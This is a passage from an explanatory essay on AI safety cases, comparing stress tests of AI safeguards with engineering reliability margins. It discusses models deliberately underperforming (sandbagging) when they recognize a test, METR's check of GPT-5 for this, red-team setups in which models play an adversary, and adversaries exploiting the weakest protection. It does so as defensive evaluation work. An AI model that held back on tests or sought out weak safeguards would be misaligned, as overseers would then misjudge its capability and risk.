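| The model did its best in the test | Its reasoning mentions holding back, or another tester gets a much higher score | Discard the result and test again |

The first rule would have applied to Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval reached 66 hours. A developer might find the rule too strict, but the remedy would be a more precise test, because using the central estimate of 12 hours would ignore a substantial chance that the assumption was already false.

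METR has tried parts of the last row. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR had an AI review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading.

Developers also need to track how well people oversee AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. A company may have enough experts and monitoring tools but skip reviews to save time or money. The number of completed reviews is therefore a better indicator of oversight than the number of reviewers.

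### How a model differs from a road

A model that recognizes a test may hold back. The tester will then record that the safeguards held against a strong opponent, even though the model wasn't trying hard. Engels and colleagues instructed their models to play the opponent. They say that training models to behave adversarially would be more realistic, but they couldn't do this with models whose owners don't allow outside training.

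Capability is also harder to reduce to one number than friction is in the car's equations, because a model can be strong at one task and weak at another. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially in METR's tests, which now include much longer tasks. But METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A safety case that relies on a model's poor judgment therefore needs a different measurement from one that relies on its weakness at coding.

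There is also no known formula for predicting the abilities of a stronger model, such as one whose time horizon is twice as long. An engineer, by contrast, can use physics to calculate braking distance at a friction value nobody has tested. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI research doesn't even have a scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement. Without such a scale, the width of a band depends partly on the choice of test.

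Unlike nature, an adversary also looks for the weakest assumption. Suppose a safety case relies on ten protections, each with an independent 5% chance of a hidden fault. An accident that tests one of them at random has a 5% chance of finding a fault. An adversary that can identify a faulty protection will succeed if any of the ten has a fault, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Control engineers do plan for adversaries, such as the worst-case disturbance in the reachability calculation, but that disturbance has a limited size and acts only where the model allows.

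### Useful warning or false comfort

These differences weaken the evidence from a successful test much more than from a failed one. If an overseer loses to a model that is only playing a role, it probably won't do better against one that is really trying. Experiments can also overturn assumptions that people already rely on. When Knight and Leveson published their results, the Airbus A310 was already using two separately written programs in its flap controls. The experiment showed that engineers could no longer assume such programs fail independently, though it didn't show that the A310 was unsafe, especially since its pilots had backup procedures.

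Developers can learn from such tests without a perfect measure of capability. If safeguards work against today's model but fail against one that is slightly better on every available measure, the safety case has almost no margin, whichever measure is best.

People can read too much into a successful stress test. A published band looks like the car's friction tolerance of 0.10, but Sahin and colleagues knew the true friction exactly because they set it in their simulator, and nobody knows a model's true ability that well. Readers may also take agreement between checks as stronger evidence than it is. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, while a calculation that assumes the judges are independent gives 99.99%.

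Developers might also tailor their safeguards to the test instead of the threat, or use a wide band to justify deploying a more capable model. If either happened often, the tests could increase the overall risk even though each one was accurate.

The case for testing seems stronger, provided that developers treat failures and successes differently. A test could narrow the range they claim but not widen it, unless they also have other evidence, such as a physical limit on what the model can reach. But each new test could then only make a safety case harder to defend, so a developer under commercial pressure would have a reason to run fewer tests. Someone else would probably have to decide which tests to run.
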